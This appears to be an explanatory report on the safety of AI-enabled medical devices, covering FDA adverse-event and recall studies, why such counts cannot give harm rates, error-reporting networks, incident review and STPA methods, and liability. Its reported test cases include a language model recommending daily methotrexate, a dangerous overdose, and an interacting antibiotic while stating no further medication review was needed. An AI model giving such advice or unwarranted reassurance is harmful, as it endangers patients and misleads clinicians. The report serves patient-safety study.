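An early search covering January 2015 to October 2021 found 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices. The researchers classified 175 of the events (66%) as hazards, 43 (16%) as harm and 11 (4%) as near misses, such as a miscalculated insulin dose that a user noticed in time. The other 37 were complaints, faults without consequences, or disruptions such as rescheduled scans.

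Problems with data were the main cause in 218 of the 266 reports (82%), errors in the algorithm's processing in 9%, and problems with how people used the device in 7%. In 203 of the 218 data cases, the machine captured no data rather than misleading data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

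Problems with use were rare, but more than half of the reports about them described harm. The published comparison groups data and algorithm problems together as device problems.

| Main cause | Reports | Reports of harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, including its data and algorithm | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Reported use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm as reported device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This may partly reflect differences in reporting. A manufacturer has to report a broken scanner arm even if it hits nobody, whereas a user who makes a harmless mistake may never mention it. If about 57 harmless use problems went unreported, the true share involving harm would be 13% for both types of problem.

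More than half of the 43 harms were extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. Some of the use problems were more dangerous. Five people had a heart attack while a home heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm", meaning a regular heartbeat. The monitor can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. One of the five, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed going to hospital because of the result. Heart rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. If it was normal in these cases, the output was correct and the user misunderstood it, which is an interaction failure.

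Later searches covered more devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all involving just 36 devices. For 71.8% of the 691 devices, the public summary of the evidence behind the clearance contained no results from a safety assessment. Some manufacturers may have done an assessment without publishing it, but a hospital choosing a product could not have read the results. Manufacturers reported a safety assessment for 36.8% of devices cleared before 2021, but for only 13.4% of those cleared later.

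*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023 to AI devices. Of these, 84 were of injuries and 2 were of deaths. The three searches found different shares of reports with an injury or death, partly because their definitions of harm differ.

| Search | Reports | Injuries and deaths, as coded in the database |
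|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 266 | 10% |
| Lin and colleagues | 489 | 6% |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 9% |

This table gives 10% for harm in the earliest search because it uses the reporters' codes. The researchers reached 16% by also counting extra X-rays and other events that the reporters had coded as malfunctions.

Disagreement over whether one type of product counts as AI can also change how dangerous the whole field appears. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app, account for 63% of Babic and colleagues' reports. The glucose monitor alone accounts for half of the injuries and both deaths. The study of 266 reports excluded glucose meters because it found no evidence in the approval documents that they used machine learning.

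### Recalls

A recall removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers in breach of the laws it enforces. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, three-quarters of them for software problems. The research letter that Reuters cited in its TruDi investigation counted 182 recalls, which involved 60 of 950 devices. According to MedTech Dive, the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, the letter's lead author, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That alone is weak evidence of a link between missing trials and recalls, because hardly any AI devices have been through trials. Lin and colleagues found reports of a randomised trial for only 6 of 691 devices.

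Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for features that made a recall more likely. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one.

The researchers then combined American adverse-event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and estimated hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 3 means that, at any given time, a device with a particular feature is three times as likely to be recalled as a similar device without it.

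| Problem reported for the device | Recalled, with the problem | Recalled, without it | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the device | 12 of 31 | 31 of 872 | 3.33 (0.97–10.71) |
| Insufficient information | 9 of 18 | 34 of 885 | 3.09 (0.90–12.87) |

Both intervals include 1, the value that would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues accepted an association when they judged it at least 80% probable, so these results are leads to follow up. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Their description suggests they recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem with a device, without separating reports made before the recall from those made after it. Since a recall draws attention to a product, it may prompt some of the reports that appear to predict it. European safety notices are also closely related to recalls, because they announce a manufacturer's corrective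 action.

Manufacturers rarely give use problems as the cause of a recall. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues sorted 162 recalls by root cause. Software design led to 68 of them (42%), "use error" was the stated cause of two, and manufacturers were still investigating another 37. This is consistent with the adverse-event reports, because a manufacturer recalls a product when it accepts that the product needs correcting, and usually has no reason to do so if it decides that the customer made a mistake. Manufacturers also do most of the analysis themselves, and the FDA checks their reasoning.

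### Why these counts do not give a rate of harm

A rate of harm is the number of injuries that AI causes divided by the number of times people use it. None of these studies could measure either number. What they counted depends on three things:

injury reports = uses × injury rate × share of injuries reported

Lin and colleagues' 30 injury reports are consistent with very different injury rates, depending on how often people used the devices and what share of injuries they reported. If people used the devices 10 million times and reported every injury, the rate would be 3 per million uses. If they used them one million times and reported one injury in ten, it would be 300 per million.

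Reporting is patchy and incomplete. Manufacturers, who have an interest in how a report describes the cause, wrote 241 of the 266 early reports. In Babic and colleagues' data, 32% of reports had no event date and none gave the location. They point out that a product with many reports may simply have a conscientious manufacturer. Lin and colleagues found no reports for 655 of the 691 devices they studied, which could mean that those devices are safe, that few hospitals use them, or that nobody recognised their errors.

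Reports seldom make clear what part the AI played in an event. The mammography machine with 184 reports contained AI, but some of the problems reported, such as a shattered radiation shield, had nothing to do with it. Babic and colleagues found two deaths, but both were misclassified, because the relatives who called the company about the glucose monitor did not indicate that it was to blame. Even a wrong result may come from a part of the product that doesn't use AI. One heart-scan program uses machine learning to trace the arteries and then an ordinary physics model to calculate blood flow, so either could cause a false result.

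Some failures most typical of AI produce no event that anyone could report. If a model misses more cases in one group of patients than in another, each miss looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Babic and colleagues note that a gradual loss of accuracy or a bias against one group does not fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction.

Much clinical AI is not regulated as a device, so manufacturers have no duty to report its failures to the FDA. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?*, a 2026 article by the technology company Cognizant, notes that the FDA had not cleared the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals used as decision-support software under their own governance. Counts based on FDA-authorised devices therefore leave out the best-documented failure of a risk score. They probably also leave out most AI scribes and general chatbots.

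### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that the network now explicitly accepts suspected AI errors, whether or not they reached a patient. Clinicians can report problems with AI scribes and chatbots as well as regulated devices. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a wider risk.

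This could fill two of the gaps in the FDA's data, by including unregulated software and by having someone other than the manufacturer look for the cause. It could also link similar events at different hospitals. If another practice had an error like the London practice's false diabetes summary, neither practice would be likely to learn of the other's case on its own.

The network still cannot calculate a rate of harm, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how often people use each tool. It also depends on staff recognising errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The large unsure group suggests that staff would never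 report many errors. The percentages are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often the tools fail.

Fear of blame is another obstacle to reporting. ECRI ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its safety concerns for 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*. It advised encouraging staff to speak up about AI and investigating what they say.

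### Reviewing one failure

After someone reports an error, the hospital has to find out how it happened. Surgeons have long done this in morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues reconstruct a death or complication without blaming anyone and decide what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose adapting these conferences to clinical AI.

The clinician who notices an error fills in a short form that records the tool, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, what staff did next, and any actual or possible harm. Investigators then secure the technical evidence, including the software version, settings and logs. A panel of clinical, technical and safety staff classifies the event and gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline.

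Preserving evidence early matters more after an AI failure than after a surgical one, because a vendor may update the model before the panel meets, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. In the London case, the original document would have shown whether the software invented the diagnosis or accurately summarised a sample letter. If no logs exist, Mui and colleagues want the panel to record that as a weakness to correct.

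The main example is a request for methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that patients take once a week. A 54-year-old woman is seeing a new doctor and asks for a refill. The records from her previous clinic list a dose of 10 mg but not how often she takes it. Her bottle is labeled for daily use. The researchers gave this case to Claude Opus 4.7, which recommended 10 mg daily and routine monitoring, with blood tests in six weeks. That would be 70 mg a week, seven times the amount in a weekly 10 mg dose. It could damage her bone marrow and liver, and might kill her.

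The panel classifies an event on four points, which for this case are as follows.

| | Question | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete records and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | How did the AI or the workflow create the risk? | The model accepted the wrong label and did not recognise a well-known danger |
| Clinical pathway | How did this affect care, or how could it have? | An unsafe prescription, if the doctor accepted the advice |
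| Corrective action | What should change? | An automatic check of how often the patient takes methotrexate, confirmation of the medication history, warnings about incomplete records, a pharmacist's review, and monitoring of similar refills |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful because they need different fixes. Better transfer of records would have removed this trigger, but the model would still have accepted the next mislabelled bottle. The mechanism also shows the limits of instructions, because the model did not mention the missing frequency even though the researchers had told it to name any missing information its recommendation depended on.

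The four points do not directly show which level failed, so the panel still needs the fault and prevention tests. The model's output was wrong, so there was a model failure. Whether there was also an interaction failure would depend on what the doctor did, but there was no doctor or patient because Mui and colleagues wrote the case themselves.

Mui and colleagues tested their classification on five illustrative cases, all about medicines. Two raters agreed on all four points in every case, but both raters, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, helped write the proposal. Even if the 20 judgements had been independent, perfect agreement would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The researchers published one agreed wording for each judgement, so readers cannot compare the raters' own versions. The written cases were also complete, whereas a real panel would have to deal with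 missing logs and conflicting memories. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively. Such a test should measure whether the same error becomes less common after a review, as well as whether reviewers agree.

### Looking for unsafe control before an event

A review of this kind starts after something has gone wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that starts with the design. It treats safety as a problem of control, where a control action is anything one part of a system does to direct another, such as raising an alert or approving a prescription. The analysis has four steps:

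1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each part receives.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous if somebody omitted it, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

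Hagiwara and colleagues applied this method to a doctor diagnosing with the help of AI. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one unsafe action, the doctor does not properly check the AI's diagnosis. In one scenario, the doctor misreads the software's technically correct explanation because it does not match how the doctor thinks about the disease.

In the methotrexate case, one control action is the doctor's approval of the refill, which is unsafe if nobody has confirmed how often the patient takes the drug. One cause could be that the AI's draft gives "daily" as a fact, without showing that the clinic's records omitted the frequency. Before anyone receives the wrong prescription, the hospital could therefore require the software to mark any dose whose only source is a patient's bottle.

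STPA can find dangers even when every part works as its makers intended. For example, an analyst who asked what happens after the Thai clinics' software rejects an unreadable photograph might have foreseen the wasted journeys. But the method does not show which of the 22 scenarios are common and which will never happen. Incident reviews provide some of that information, although they miss errors that nobody notices.

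The results also depend on what analysts choose to include. Hagiwara and colleagues chose to leave out poor data and algorithm failures. Data problems made up 82% of the 266 early FDA reports, so most of those events would have been outside their analysis. Their analysis might have identified that the doctor approved methotrexate without checking, but not that the records were incomplete. They have not yet tested their proposed interface with clinicians.

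A hospital can use the two methods together. The control diagram, drawn before launch, can serve as the written design record needed for the fault test. If a review then finds an event missing from the diagram, the hospital can add it and look for related dangers.

### Where the fault lies and where to repair it

In the methotrexate case, the model gave the dangerous advice, but all five corrective actions change the hospital's software or procedures rather than the model. This is sensible because the level that failed is not always the best one to fix.

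A hospital usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, but it can add a rule that blocks any prescription for daily methotrexate until a pharmacist approves it. The rule also covers errors from other sources. Suppose the AI wrongly proposes daily methotrexate for five patients a year, and doctors make the same mistake unaided for two. Correcting the model perfectly would prevent five errors, while the rule would stop all seven. A rule is also easy to test, whereas a vendor that retrains a language model cannot be certain it will never repeat the mistake.

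However, the rule doesn't cover other drugs. In another of Mui and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take warfarin, and wrote that no further medication review was necessary. If a hospital only adds a rule after each error, its rules will cover only the kinds of error that have already happened. The hospital should also report the error to the developer, because other hospitals may use the same model without the rule.

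Changing the model can also be the right repair when the fault lies elsewhere. Dim rooms and a badly chosen rule caused the wasted journeys in Thailand, but the model would have rejected fewer photographs if it had been trained on dim ones.

Confusing the two questions can end an investigation too early. The maker of the home heart monitor attributed the five heart-attack reports to use error because the labelling stated that the device does not detect heart attacks. Even if the maker is right about the fault, relabelling is unlikely to help someone with chest pain who sees the word "normal". A warning beside the result, with advice to call an ambulance if symptoms persist, would probably help more. A maker of radiotherapy planning software treated the questions separately in two reports. It maintained that its product had worked as designed, but said it would consider making the software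 easier to use so that customers would not repeat the mistake.

### Who is responsible

The fault test identifies parts that fell short without assigning blame. Responsibility is a separate question, and a court may have to decide who pays an injured patient. *AI liability*, a January 2026 opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes dividing responsibility among the developer, the health system and the clinician. The table applies this division to the methotrexate case.

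| | General responsibilities | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training data, accurate claims, known limitations, notice of updates | Test whether the model questions dangerous doses, and tell buyers if it does not |
| Hospital | Purchasing, local testing, workflow, training | Decide whether doctors may use the tool for refills, and add a check on frequency |
| Clinician | Appropriate use, checking in proportion to the risk, recording reasons | Confirm the frequency before signing |

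The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, takes a similar view. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports on a brief the AMA issued that autumn. In it, the AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, and argues that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. The evidence on human review, including the results from the Kenyan clinics, supports this argument.

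An earlier, non-binding AMA framework covers responsibility for AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it bases accountability on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who approves daily methotrexate has the authority to refuse and ought to know the danger, so much of the responsibility would remain with the doctor. A surgeon whose navigation screen shows the wrong position may have no way of knowing, so more of the responsibility would shift to whoever made or maintained the system.

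NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the doctor, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

A good argument for the first of these protections is that a doctor who fears a lawsuit for disagreeing with the software, as two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study did, is a poor safeguard against its errors. But a doctor can also injure a patient by ignoring a correct warning, and under-reliance was the more common problem in the Kenyan trial. Protecting every refusal would weaken the incentive to take good advice seriously. A law could instead protect doctors who recorded a clinical reason for their refusal, which would fit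 the *AI liability* article's proposal that clinicians briefly log why they override the AI.

The proposal on defective products depends on what counts as a defect. A model that works as advertised still misses some sick patients. If a hospital sends home everyone the model clears, a sick patient the model missed may have no claim against the developer under the proposal, and the hospital would be the more obvious party to hold responsible. The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, and developers have an interest in describing their products as mere support for a doctor's decision.

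Many countries have no settled law on who is liable when AI makes an error. The *AI liability* article cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which fewer than one in ten countries in the European region had liability standards for such errors. It adds that the United States has no coordinated national approach. If the TruDi lawsuits reach a judgment, they may show how a court would treat injured patients' claims against the companies behind an AI system.

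Any such dispute needs the same evidence as a safety review. According to Cognizant, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and to report serious incidents immediately to the provider and the authorities. Six months may be too short for a missed cancer, which might not be discovered for a year or more.

Safety reviews and lawsuits also need different degrees of secrecy. Mui and colleagues note that American hospitals may be able to hold reviews under legal protections for patient-safety work, which encourage staff to speak candidly. The same protections can prevent an injured patient from learning what the panel discussed. A hospital can reduce this conflict by storing the AI's input, output and version in the patient's ordinary medical record, where the patient can obtain them, and keeping only the panel's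 discussion confidential.
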